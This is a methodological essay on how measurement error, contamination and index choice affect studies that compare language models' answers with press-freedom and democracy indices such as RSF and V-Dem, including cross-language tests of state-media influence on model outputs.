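Even a fair model would show a negative slope if RSF's scores contained random error. If three countries all have a true score of 70 but RSF publishes 80, 70 and 60, an accurate model gives each of them 70, and its misalignments are −10, 0 and +10. The model then seems to underrate the country with the highest RSF score and overrate the one with the lowest.

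To calculate the size of the effect, let W be the published score, T the true level, and M the score from an accurate model. Both scores contain some error:

W = T + e

M = T + u.

Assume that the errors e and u average zero and are unrelated to each other and to the true level. The misalignment is

M − W = u − e.

A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Here the misalignment and the published score have only e in common, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −Var(e). The slope is

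−Var(e) ÷ (Var(T) + Var(e)) = −(1 − reliability).

If RSF's scores had a reliability of 0.75, an accurate model would show a slope of −0.25, almost exactly what Loaiza and colleagues found. But random error can't explain why the models' scores are lower on average, because random errors average out to zero.

Medical researchers have known for decades that plotting the difference between two measurements against either one can show a misleading trend. In *Comparing methods of measurement*, Bland and Altman (1995) used 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm, the standard method. The difference between the readings tended to fall as the arm reading rose (a correlation of −0.14), but to rise with the finger reading (+0.44). They recommend plotting the difference against the average of the two measurements instead.

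Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022), in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used...*, show that using the average misleads when the standard is nearly perfect, as when researchers compare a phone app that estimates calories from photos with a dietician who uses a precise scale. In that case, regressing on the standard gives the right answer. They suggest that the true variance should be at least 100 times the error variance, a reliability of 0.99. Using the average also doesn't remove the effect of scale use. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that the plot shows a trend whenever one measure has a wider range than the other.

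Taffé and colleagues give a formula that covers both an imperfect key and a model that compresses the scale. If the model's score rises by b points for each point of true press freedom, the slope of the misalignment is

b × reliability − 1.

For the pooled slope to be −0.251, b × reliability must equal 0.749. The table gives b for several levels of reliability.

| Reliability of the RSF score | Points the models' scores rise per point of true freedom |
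|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 |

### Is a reliability of 0.75 plausible?

Outsiders can't calculate the reliability of RSF's index. If it were 0.75 and the published scores had a standard deviation of 16 points, the errors would have a standard deviation of 8 points, and about a third of countries would have scores more than 8 points from their true values.

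For comparison, V-Dem's 68 percent interval for the United States on the Liberal Democracy Index is the score plus or minus about 0.055. If that were typical, and countries' scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, the reliability would be 1 − 0.055² ÷ 0.25², or about 0.95. But V-Dem's intervals don't include errors that all of a country's experts share, which also count as error here. In Bush and Platas's experiment, Ugandan experts rated their country about 10 points higher than foreign experts did, so an 8-point error from an unlucky mix of respondents is possible.

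Loaiza and colleagues tried to validate the RSF score by comparing it with surveys of trust in the news. After they removed four outliers, the score explained about 9 percent of the variation in trust across 41 countries in 2024. This comparison doesn't help estimate the score's reliability, because people can trust a censored press and distrust a free one.

The differences between the models are more informative, because all six were scored against the same answer key and error in the key should tilt all six lines by a similar amount. That error can't explain why the multiple-choice slopes range from −0.18 to −0.67. DeepSeek's slope also suggests a limit on the error in the key. If DeepSeek's answers don't exaggerate the differences between countries or share RSF's errors, the key's reliability must be at least 1 − 0.177, or about 0.82.

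Comparing category scores with totals also helps test whether error alone explains the slopes. The slopes for individual models average −0.34 and use RSF's five category scores, with 895 observations from 179 countries. The pooled slope of −0.251 uses one total per country. If the errors in the five categories were independent, averaging the categories would cut the error variance to a fifth. A slope of −0.34 caused only by error would then shrink to about −0.1, assuming that a country's true scores are similar in all five categories. The actual slope shrank much less, so either the same errors affect all five categories, perhaps because a country's respondents are strict or lenient throughout, or the models really do compress the scale.

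Error in the key probably accounts for part of the pooled slope, and scale use for another part. The remainder could reflect the mechanism Loaiza and colleagues propose, but their data don't show how large it is. An evaluator could learn more by asking each model about facts that the questionnaire covers, such as whether a licensing law exists, in both free and repressive countries. If critical news coverage misleads the models, they should get more of these facts wrong for the free countries, and the errors should always make those countries look less free.

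### Home bias

Loaiza and colleagues also report that five of the six models favour the country where their developer is based. The clearest case is DeepSeek, which scored China nearly 20 points higher than RSF did. Compression of the scale doesn't explain this result, because DeepSeek's fitted line predicts a gap close to zero for any country that RSF scores between 15 and 30.

The evidence for the other models is less consistent. In the abstract and a figure, Mistral is the exception, with a negative bias towards France. The appendix also gives a negative value, −2.91, but the text gives a positive one, 2.29. For Falcon's bias towards the United Arab Emirates, the text gives 1.9 and the appendix gives 18.02.

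Part of the confusion may come from different expectations of an unbiased model. The appendix compares the gap for the home country with the model's average gap for other countries. This makes a model with a steep slope look biased towards any repressive home country. Falcon's score for the Emirates was about 1.4 points above RSF's, while its scores for other countries averaged 16.6 points below, which gives the figure of 18. But RSF scored the Emirates at about 31, and Falcon's line predicts a gap near zero for any country at that level. Falcon therefore scored its home country much as it scored other repressive countries.

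Mistral was harsher on France than on the average country, but milder than on other countries with a similarly free press. The appendix implies that it scored France about 14.8 points below RSF's score, compared with an average of 11.85 points below. But France's RSF score was about 79, and at that level Mistral's line predicts a score about 19 points below RSF's.

Each of these estimates depends on a single home country, and the reported standard errors don't reflect this. For DeepSeek, the standard error is 0.777 both for its average misalignment across all countries and for its bias towards China, although a result for one country should be much less certain than an average over 179. An evaluator could check the result by calculating the same "home bias" for every other country and seeing how unusual the real home country is. Comparing models with one another would avoid relying on the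 index. If DeepSeek and Qwen both rate China higher than the American, French and Emirati models do, that difference doesn't depend on RSF's score for China.

### Why Weidmann and colleagues write "difference"

Weidmann and colleagues also gave experts' questions to language models, but they were more careful about treating the experts' answers as correct. They asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to rate 171 countries for 2023 on 53 of V-Dem's expert-rated indicators. Each prompt contained V-Dem's question, its answer levels, and the country's name. The exercise cost less than €150, compared with tens of thousands of euros for human experts, by the researchers' estimate.

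GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.28 points below V-Dem's, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 4, and were lower in about 80 percent of countries. Llama's averaged 0.5 points above V-Dem's and were higher in 97 percent. The researchers call these gaps "differences" rather than "errors" because nobody knows the true value. The next table shows what the averages would mean if V-Dem's experts were off by 0.3 points.

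| V-Dem's experts are, on average | GPT-4o's true error | Llama 3.1's true error |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| 0.3 points too generous | +0.02 | +0.80 |
| 0.3 points too harsh | −0.58 | +0.20 |

GPT-4o could be too pessimistic or almost exactly right. But in every row Llama is 0.78 points more generous than GPT-4o, so the study shows that at least one of the models has a consistent leaning. Weidmann and colleagues don't always keep to their own distinction, because elsewhere in the article they write that GPT-4o "underestimated" democracy and was "too pessimistic", which assumes that the experts were right.

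Both models matched V-Dem's expert coders almost perfectly where the coders agreed with one another, and differed from them more where the coders disagreed. The published article measures disagreement by the width of V-Dem's intervals. An earlier version used the standard deviation of the coders' ratings, which averages about 0.25 points in Denmark and 1.25 in Rwanda. With about six coders per question, the standard error of their average is 0.25 ÷ √6, or 0.10, for Denmark and 1.25 ÷ √6, or 0.51, for Rwanda. A half-point gap between a model and the coders' average on one question is therefore about five standard errors in Denmark but one in Rwanda, so counting both as the same mistake would be a poor way to grade the model.

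The limits of the scale may also contribute to this pattern. Denmark gets the top rating on many indicators, so a model that tends to give high ratings can't rate it any higher. For countries in the middle of the scale, ratings can differ in both directions, among coders as well as between coders and models.

Models can also differ from experts on concrete questions. Weidmann and colleagues looked more closely at El Salvador and Niger, using four indicators that are fairly easy to observe, such as whether the government bans parties, and four that are harder, such as how political power depends on social class. For El Salvador, Llama's answers were about as far from the experts' on the easy indicators as on the hard ones. The same was true of GPT-4o's answers for Niger. A gap on an easy indicator is a better candidate for a real mistake, because an evaluator can check whether a party was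 banned.

The average of the two models' ratings was within about 0.1 points of the experts' ratings for both easy and difficult countries. Averaging worked because the models happened to lean in opposite directions. If both had been pessimistic, the average would have been too, and an evaluator can't know which way a model leans without first comparing its ratings with experts' ratings.

### Newer models on the same questions

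In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated this test in September 2026 with three newer models. GPT-6 Luna is a low-cost model from OpenAI, Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small open-weight model, and JEV, from TypeSafe, picks from a fixed list of answers without writing text. They also recalculated the results for the two older models.

| Model | Correlation with V-Dem | Average difference | Exact matches | Exact matches where V-Dem's rating had changed since 2022 |
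|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

GPT-6 Luna's average is closer to the experts' than GPT-4o's, but its correlation is no higher. Stronger models might do better, since Luna is far from OpenAI's best.

Denney and DiGiuseppe's correlation of 0.63 is the average of separate correlations for each country, calculated across its 53 indicators. It therefore reflects how well the model's ratings match a country's relative strengths and weaknesses, for instance that its elections are freer than its courts, rather than how well the model ranks countries. In a country where nearly every indicator gets the top rating, there is little variation to match, so the correlation can be low even if the model gets almost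 everything right. The correlation is also unaffected by a constant gap between the model's ratings and the index's. If Llama's ratings were all half a point lower, its correlation would still be 0.50, but its average difference from the index would be zero.

GPT-6 Luna's confidence is a poor guide to whether it agrees with V-Dem. On average, it gave its chosen rating a probability of 91 percent, but the rating matched V-Dem's only 52 percent of the time. JEV's probabilities were much closer to how often its ratings matched V-Dem's.

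### When the model has seen the answer key

V-Dem published its 2023 ratings in March 2024, after developers trained the older models but before they trained GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and JEV. The newer models' training data may therefore have included the published scores, in which case their agreement with V-Dem is partly recall. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that this contamination may favour the newer models in the comparison.

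A contaminated model can look better than an accurate one. Suppose a model's answer is the average of the published score and an accurate estimate. In the example with a reliability of 0.75, its slope would be −0.125, compared with −0.25 for an accurate model that doesn't use the index, because its answer includes half of each error in the published score. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the contaminated model was better at assessing press freedom.

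RSF publishes only totals and category scores, so the models in Loaiza and colleagues' study couldn't have memorised RSF's answers to the 117 questions. Misalignments of 12 to 17 points also make it unlikely that most of the models were reproducing RSF's scores. Memorisation is a greater risk with V-Dem, because it publishes a rating for every indicator.

The usual test is to compare a model's performance on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gave models prediction questions and found that accuracy was between 5 and 26 percentage points higher when the outcome was known before the cutoff. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested how well models infer voters' race from their names. Because the models might have memorised North Carolina's public voter file, the study compared people who registered before and after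 each model's cutoff, leaving out the month after it as a buffer. Claude Haiku correctly identified the race of 82.6 percent of the earlier voters and 81.5 percent of the later ones, so memorised records probably don't explain its accuracy.

However, a model may have been trained on data from after its stated cutoff. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) points out that the cutoff usually refers to the main stage of training, and developers can use newer data in later stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025, but Google released it in February 2026. It is safer to use index scores published after the model's release and to turn off its web search.

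Testing a model on democracy ratings released after its training cutoff doesn't rule out contamination, because most scores barely change from one year to the next. Weidmann and colleagues chose the 2023 ratings because V-Dem released them after the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and concluded that this ruled out contamination. But Denney and DiGiuseppe found that only 877 of the 9,041 ratings had changed since 2022. A model that had memorised the 2022 ratings, which V-Dem published in March 2023, could have got about 90 percent of the 2023 ratings right without any information about 2023.

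GPT-4o matched only 49 percent of the ratings, so it wasn't reproducing the whole dataset from memory. The ratings that changed between 2022 and 2023 are a stricter test of memorisation. GPT-4o matched 36 percent of these and about 50 percent of the unchanged ones, while GPT-6 Luna matched 38 and 53 percent. If Luna had memorised the 2023 ratings, its match rate should have fallen less than GPT-4o's on the changed ones, but it fell by about as much. This is some evidence against heavy memorisation, though not against partial recall. The drop doesn't prove that either model was recalling the 2022 ratings, because ratings tend to change in unstable countries, which are harder to rate anyway.

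An evaluator working in December 2026 could record a model's answers about 2026 and grade them when V-Dem publishes its ratings in March 2027, focusing mainly on the ratings that change. Those ratings can't have influenced the answers, but the model may also lack information about events late in the year, so a wrong answer could result from outdated information.

V-Dem revises its past scores, which allows a test without this drawback. For example, version 14 might give a country a 3 for judicial independence in 2023, and version 16 a 2 for the same year. Only V-Dem's estimate has changed, so a model that relies on its own knowledge should not match the older score more often than the newer one. If its answers match the older version clearly more often across hundreds of such revisions, it has probably memorised that version.

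Very precise answers are another warning sign. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) argues that a model reciting a published survey would get each country's figure almost exactly right. An evaluator can likewise ask a model for Finland's 2024 RSF score. If it answers 86.55, the index was in its training data, although the model may not use that number when it answers questions about Finland's press laws.

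## Using an index to explain differences in model behaviour

An evaluator who uses an index as an explanatory variable has to show that the model's behaviour changes because of what the index measures, and not because of another difference between free and unfree countries.

The most detailed attempt so far is *State media control influences large language models*, which Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*. They argue that governments that control their media also influence language models, because the models learn from text those governments wrote or allowed. Five of their six studies are about China. The sixth uses RSF's index to test whether the pattern holds in other countries.

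### One question in two languages

Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. If nearly everyone who writes Turkmen lives under Turkmenistan's media laws, those laws should affect most Turkmen text. The 70 percent threshold excludes every country whose main language is Arabic, Spanish, French or English.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about 134 questions per country, 4,941 in all, on the country itself, its institutions and its leading politicians. They answered each question in the local language and in English. GPT-4o translated the answers so that a judge model could read both in the same language and pick the one that reflected more positively on the country. The judge saw each pair twice, once in each language. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged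 the Anthropic ones.

The outcome for each country is the share of judgments in which the local-language answer won. A share of 50 percent means the language made no difference. The researchers compared these shares with the average of each country's 2022 and 2023 RSF scores, because the models' training data ran to 2023 and RSF's scores before 2022 used a different method.

The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. The paper shows this with plots and averages for RSF's five classes, but gives no slope or correlation and doesn't adjust for other differences between countries, such as wealth. In a later rerun with newer models, the correlation between press freedom and the share of cases where the local-language answer was more favourable was −0.89.

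Results at either end of the index can produce a slope. For the freest countries, the two Claude models were close to 50 percent, but the GPT models tended to be less favourable in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues suggest that competing news outlets produce more negative news. Some of the GPT models' slope may therefore reflect critical journalism in places like Denmark rather than propaganda in places like Turkmenistan. Reporting only the slope would hide this.

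The outcome is also a loose measure of how favourable an answer is to a government. For most countries, GPT-4o picked two incumbent and two opposition politicians, with nine questions about each. About one in eight questions (630 of 4,941, by the counts in the supplement) are about opposition figures. An answer that praises a Turkish opposition leader might reflect well on Turkey without being favourable to its government. The pattern was weaker for questions about politicians, which the researchers attribute to Claude's reluctance to judge political figures. Mixing incumbents with their opponents could also weaken the pattern, and it would be easy to analyse the two groups separately.

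### What the comparison removes, and what it leaves

Suppose a model describes Norway's courts more kindly than Turkmenistan's. Norway may simply have better courts. Comparing two answers about the same courts avoids this problem:

local-language answer = facts about the country + the model's general attitude to it + effect of the local language

English answer = facts about the country + the model's general attitude to it + effect of English

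local-language answer − English answer = effect of the local language − effect of English.

Anything that affects both answers equally cancels out, including how well the country is governed, whether it is at war and how the question is worded. Differences between the languages remain, and these can still mislead if they vary with press freedom.

| Other possible explanation | Evidence in the study | What remains open |
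|---|---|---|
| Texts in some languages are more positive about everything | Answers about the United States and China did not generally show the same pattern | People may be positive only about their own country |
| English text is harsher about unfree countries | Results were similar with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, except for Sonnet with Chinese | Spanish text may be harsher about them too |
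| Translation softens criticism | GPT models gave similar results in both display languages; the Claude results were weaker in the local language | GPT-4o did all the translating |
| Models know less in languages with little text online | None directly | Small languages may get vaguer, kinder answers |
| People in some countries like their government more | None | Censorship and real approval can produce similar text |

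The amount of text in each language is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Icelandic, Estonian and Maltese have few speakers but are spoken in countries with relatively free media, while Turkish and Vietnamese have a lot of text online but are spoken mainly in countries with little press freedom. An evaluator could check this by adding the number of web pages in each language to the regression.

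Translation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. To decide which languages GPT-4o could handle, the researchers had it translate 108 questions into each language and back, then measured how closely the results matched the original meaning. This can catch a garbled question about parliament, but it may miss a change in tone, which determines which answer seems more favourable.

Region is a bigger problem. The ten countries in RSF's two lowest classes are all in Asia, counting Turkey, and four of them have Turkic national languages. Ten of the eleven countries in the two highest classes are in Europe. The eleventh is South Africa, which the study covers through Afrikaans, a language descended from Dutch that only a minority of South Africans speak at home. If people writing in some Asian languages tend to be more respectful about their own country, that habit could look like an effect of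 press freedom. The European countries are also much richer than most of the Asian ones.

Rich countries with unfree media would help separate wealth from press freedom, but the obvious candidates, such as Saudi Arabia and Qatar, share Arabic with many other countries and so fail the 70 percent rule. Loaiza and colleagues asked about countries without needing a separate language for each, so they could choose more freely. They repeated their analysis on 22 countries selected to balance wealth and press freedom.

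The sixteen countries in RSF's middle class are more regionally mixed, and include Japan, Nepal, Israel, Brazil and Haiti as well as nine European countries. If the relationship also held among these sixteen, region would be a less convincing explanation. But their scores are within 15 points of each other, so the index is less reliable for comparing them, and finding no relationship would prove little.

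Safety training could produce the same correlation without any state-written text in the training data. A model asked about the king in Thai may infer that the user is in Thailand, where insulting him is a crime, and soften its answer. Osmonbekov reports that the Oversight Board found several models reluctant to criticise restrictive governments even in English, a pattern the Board calls "censorship-by-proxy". Testing open-weight models before and after safety training would help to distinguish its effect from that of state-written text.

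### What the China studies add

The correlation across 37 countries can't show how the media affect a model, so Waight and colleagues traced each step for China, using articles they could link to government scripts or a Communist Party study app.

About 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text used to train language models, overlapped heavily with this state-coordinated material. That is 1.64 percent of the collection's Chinese documents, but the share reached 24 percent among those mentioning particular leaders or political institutions. This shows that the material is available to AI companies, though not that every company used it.

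The researchers then gave commercial models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them nearly word for word, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

Only the next study changed the training data. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a fairly small open-weight model trained on little Chinese text, and trained it further on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other articles from state-controlled media had a weaker effect, even though the researchers matched them to the scripted ones by topic and date. Randomly chosen Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favourable, so part of the language gap could come from ordinary Chinese writing, although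 censorship shapes that writing too.

A peer reviewer objected that commercial models learn from far more varied data, of which only a small share is propaganda. The researchers agree that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism. The data a model trains on last also tends to influence it more, and Llama was trained on the new articles after its main training.

In the remaining two studies, the researchers asked commercial models questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer came from, judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance. Questions from real users gave similar results to the researchers' own.

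Together these studies are good evidence that state media affect what models write about China in Chinese. They are weaker evidence for the same explanation in the other 37 countries, because nobody has traced Uzbek or Turkish state media through training data in this way, and because China's government scripts the news unusually closely.

### The rerun on newer models

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* acknowledges that companies had essentially retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated the work on newer models. A page on their companion website, *Cross-National Audit*, covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Local-language answers were again more favourable where the press was less free.

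The method changed in several ways. Six models judged most of the answers, and four of them were also among the models being tested. GPT-OSS-120B alone judged the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The website's plot includes China for reference, which is why Good Authority refers to 38 countries and the paper to 37.

The researchers also left out any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the paper had kept refusals. This can change which language seems to produce more favourable answers. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions in the local language only, and its local-language answer wins 42 of the other 70 comparisons. Leaving out the refusals gives 42 ÷ 70, or 60 percent, so the model seems more favourable in the local language. Keeping the refusals and counting each as a loss gives 42 percent, so it seems less favourable.

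Excluding refusals hardly affects the results for GPT-5.5, which refused only 2.5 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent. The software that detects refusals looks for set phrases and may miss evasive answers that contain none of them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which tested four Chinese models, warns that counting only explicit refusals understates how often models avoid political questions in Chinese. An evaluator should publish the results both with and without refusals.

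A small language gap doesn't mean that a model is neutral. In *Model Audit*, the Chinese-language answers of DeepSeek V4 Pro about China beat its English ones only 59 percent of the time, because the English ones were already very favourable. To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* uses a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players. It gives each combination of model and language a strength, and if two answers have strengths a and b, then

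chance that the first answer wins = a ÷ (a + b).

A win rate of 59 percent gives the Chinese answers odds of about 1.4 to 1 (0.59 ÷ 0.41) of beating the English ones, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the answer more favourable to China were about 40 times the average model's. Subtracting the English results from the Chinese ones removes this bias along with the effect of the facts about the country, so an evaluator looking for the most biased model also has to compare models within one language.

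Another page, *Memorization Evidence*, reports that newer models reproduce more state-coordinated phrases than older ones. Part of this increase may come from a change in the instructions. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without commentary, but kept the older models' answers to the original instructions.

The rerun makes it unlikely that the pattern was specific to a few old models. It doesn't help rule out region or wealth as explanations, because it uses the same 37 countries.

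### Press freedom and state control of the media

Waight and colleagues' explanation is about governments that control what the media publish. RSF's index also covers factors such as whether news outlets can survive financially and whether journalists are safe. A country can score badly because criminal gangs kill reporters, even if the government has little influence over what newspapers print.

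Since RSF averages five categories, a 40-point difference in safety alone changes the overall score by 8 points. A country that scores 60 in every category gets 60 overall, which is in the middle of RSF's five classes. A country with the same scores except for a 20 on safety gets 52, one class lower, even though the state may control the media equally in both.

At a peer reviewer's suggestion, the researchers repeated the analysis with five V-Dem measures.

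| V-Dem measure | What it covers | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Content regulation | What the law allows the state to remove from the internet | Partial, because practice can differ from the law |
| Censorship in practice | How often the government blocks or filters political sites | Partial |
| Censorship capacity | Whether the government could block sites if it wanted to | Weak, because it may not use this power |
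| Freedom of expression | Freedom of the press, political discussion, research and culture | Broad, like RSF's index |
| Indoctrination coherence | How far the media can deliver a single political doctrine | Closest |

The results were similar for all five measures, though weaker for censorship capacity. The researchers cite Haiti as one reason, since its government has little technical ability to censor the internet but media freedom there is still limited. These checks suggest that the finding doesn't depend on how RSF treats safety or money. They don't settle whether it depends on region, because all five measures divide countries in roughly the same way.

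Blocking a website also does not necessarily keep its text out of a model's training data. If Turkmenistan blocks an exile newspaper, its citizens may be unable to read it, but a company collecting web pages from abroad still can. Censorship that stops people from writing criticism should affect a model more. An evaluator interested in training data therefore needs a measure of what gets published, and a measure of website blocking is a poor substitute.

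Lists of state media come closer to this. The State Media Monitor, described in Dragomir's *Independent by Exception* (2026), covers 588 state and public media entries in 168 jurisdictions and classes 493 of them as controlled or captured by the state or by interests tied to it. But counting outlets gives a national broadcaster the same weight as a small magazine. The list also changes. The 2026 edition dropped nine Hungarian entries after the change of government there, so an evaluator testing a model trained in 2024 should use an earlier edition.

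Even a complete list of state outlets would miss much of their influence. In the CulturaX study, only 12 percent of the documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site. The rest often came from other sites that had copied the wording. Measuring how much of a language's web text repeats state media would fit the explanation better than any country index, but it would first require collecting state media in all 37 languages.

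### How errors in the index change the slope

Random error in an answer key can create a slope that isn't there. In an explanatory variable, it has the opposite effect and makes a real slope look flatter. As before, a country's published score W is its true level T plus an error e. Let Y be the share of judgments that favour the local-language answer, and let v be everything else that affects this share:

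Y = a + bT + v.

The evaluator wants to know b but can only regress Y on W. If e and v are both unrelated to T, the estimated slope is

Cov(W, Y) ÷ Var(W) = b × reliability + Cov(e, v) ÷ Var(W).

When the index's errors are uncorrelated with the other influences on the model, the last term is zero. Suppose the true slope is −0.5, so each extra point of press freedom lowers the share by half a percentage point. If the true variance is 240 and the error variance is 60, the reliability is 0.8, and the evaluator would understate the effect by finding a slope of −0.4.

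Errors tied to region or language can do the reverse. Suppose that the index scores half the countries 6 points too low and the other half 6 points too high. Suppose also that translation makes the local-language answers 10 percentage points more favourable in the first half and 10 points less favourable in the second. The covariance of e and v is then −6 × 10 = −60, which adds −60 ÷ 300 = −0.2 to the slope. (The 6-point errors account for 36 of the 60 points of error variance, and the rest is random.)

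| True slope | Errors in the index | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Random | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | Partly tied to region | −0.6 |
| 0 | Random | 0 |
| 0 | Partly tied to region | −0.2 |

In the last row, press freedom has no effect, but the evaluator would still report one. This example assumes that both halves have the same average true level of press freedom. In the 37 countries, true levels also differ by region, so any other regional difference that affects the answers could distort the slope even if RSF's scores were perfect.

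Mistakes by the judge can also change the slope. If the judge picks the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, regardless of which language the answer came from, a true share of 80 percent becomes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent, while a true share of 50 percent stays the same. Every gap from 50 percent shrinks by a fifth, and so does the slope. In the Chinese study, correcting the judge's choices with human labels made little difference. Waight and colleagues describe no such check for the other languages, and a translator that regularly drops criticism could make the gap larger there.

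The correlation of −0.89 puts a rough limit on how much random error the index contains. If the index's errors are unrelated to the models' answers, its reliability is at least 0.79, the square of the correlation. With only 38 countries, a 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.80 to −0.94, so that minimum could be as low as 0.64. These countries also include both extremes of the scale, which raises the reliability. If the index and the models share a regional slant, the correlation could be this high even if the index were much less reliable.

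## Testing whether the finding survives another index

An evaluator can't observe an index's errors directly, but can check whether a finding depends on them by repeating the analysis with another index. If a model refuses more often for repressive governments under both V-Dem's labels and Freedom House's, an error that only one publisher makes can't explain the result, though an error that both make still could.

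### What happened when political scientists swapped indices

Political scientists have run this check for decades, mostly in research on why some countries become democratic. In *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, Casper and Tufis (2003) tested an existing model of democratisation in more than 120 countries, using several highly correlated measures of democracy. Some results held with every measure, but most did not. In *Does the Choice of Democracy Measure Matter?*, Högström (2013) compared Freedom House's ratings with Polity IV, the previous version of Polity. The factors that seemed to explain democracy differed greatly between the two.

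More recent data show the same problem. In regressions covering 1973 to 2017, income per person significantly predicts a country's level of democracy if the scores come from V-Dem or Freedom House, but not if they come from Polity.

But counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement. An effect of 2.1 standard errors is significant at the usual 5 percent level and one of 1.8 is not, although the two may hardly differ. These studies also treat democracy as the outcome to explain, whereas AI evaluators mostly use it to sort countries or to predict a model's behaviour. The studies therefore don't show how often AI evaluators' findings would fail with another index.

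Elff and Ziaja (2018), in *Method Factors in Democracy Indicators*, tested whether each publisher leaves its own mark on its scores. They took 23 indicators from EIU, Freedom House, Polity IV and V-Dem, covering 157 countries from 2006 to 2014, and modelled each one as

indicator = constant + λ × concept + κ × publisher effect + random error.

A concept is something that several publishers measure, such as civil rights. A publisher effect is whatever one publisher's indicators share with each other but not with other publishers' indicators. When Elff and Ziaja analysed countries' average scores, most indicators reflected the concept more strongly than the publisher effect. In changes from one year to the next, publisher effects were at least as strong as the concepts. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, adding publisher effects improved the model from 0.83 to 0.90 for averages and from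 0.52 to 0.86 for yearly changes.

A publisher effect may arise because one publisher notices a change before the others do, so it isn't necessarily a bias. Elff and Ziaja suspect that publishers often adjust their scores at different times and converge later. They also assume in their model that the publisher effects are unrelated to one another, so a slant shared by all four publishers would count as part of the concept.

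Lueders and Lust (2017), in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, similarly found that indicators of regime type correlate highly but rarely agree on whether a regime has changed. An evaluator can therefore expect the main indices to agree fairly well when comparing countries' levels of democracy, but not when testing whether models' answers reflect last year's decline.

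Small coding decisions can matter as much as the choice of index. *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* re-examines a finding that gains in democracy provoke a public backlash. Other reasonable ways of coding the measures gave the finding little or no support.

### Why a high correlation isn't enough

Between 1972 and 2018, Freedom House's ratings and V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index had a correlation of 0.92. Much of that correlation comes from countries at the two ends of the scale. If two indices have equally large and unrelated errors, their correlation equals the share of each index's variance that comes from true differences between countries. Suppose the true levels have a variance of 92 across the world and the errors have a variance of 8, which gives a correlation of 92 ÷ (92 + 8), or 0.92. Middling countries resemble one another more, so the variance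 of their true levels might be only 8. Among them, the correlation would be 8 ÷ (8 + 8), or 0.5. Middling countries are also the most likely to change groups when an evaluator changes indices.

Indices can also disagree widely about a single country. The Washington Post's *How do you measure democracy?* plots Freedom House and Polity IV scores for Russia, which had moved far apart by about 2000, with Freedom House rating the country much less favorably. Hungary's scores fell sharply on V-Dem and Freedom House between 2010 and 2018, while Polity kept the country at +10.

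### An invented example with eight countries

The countries and numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator requests 200 satirical limericks about each of eight governments and labels a country restrictive if it scores below 50 out of 100 on an index.

| Country | Refusal rate | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 | 12 |
| B | 36% | 18 | 15 |
| C | 30% | 25 | 30 |
| D | 34% | 46 | 55 |
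| E | 12% | 54 | 45 |
| F | 16% | 72 | 75 |
| G | 10% | 85 | 82 |
| H | 14% | 93 | 95 |

The two indices have a correlation of 0.98 and classify only D and E differently. Index 1 labels D restrictive and E free, and Index 2 does the opposite. The next table gives the average refusal rate in each group.

| Analysis | Restrictive | Free | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index 1 | 35.0% | 13.0% | 22.0 |
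| Index 2 | 29.5% | 18.5% | 11.0 |
| Index 1, cut-off at 45 | 35.3% | 17.2% | 18.1 |
| Index 1, cut-off at 55 | 30.4% | 13.3% | 17.1 |
| Without D and E | 35.3% | 13.3% | 22.0 |

An evaluator can check whether the finding depends on the choice of index by repeating the analysis with another one. In this case, doing so halves the gap. The second index should measure the same construct as the first. If an evaluator replaces V-Dem's electoral index with RSF's press freedom score, a different result may mean only that fair elections and a free press don't always go together.

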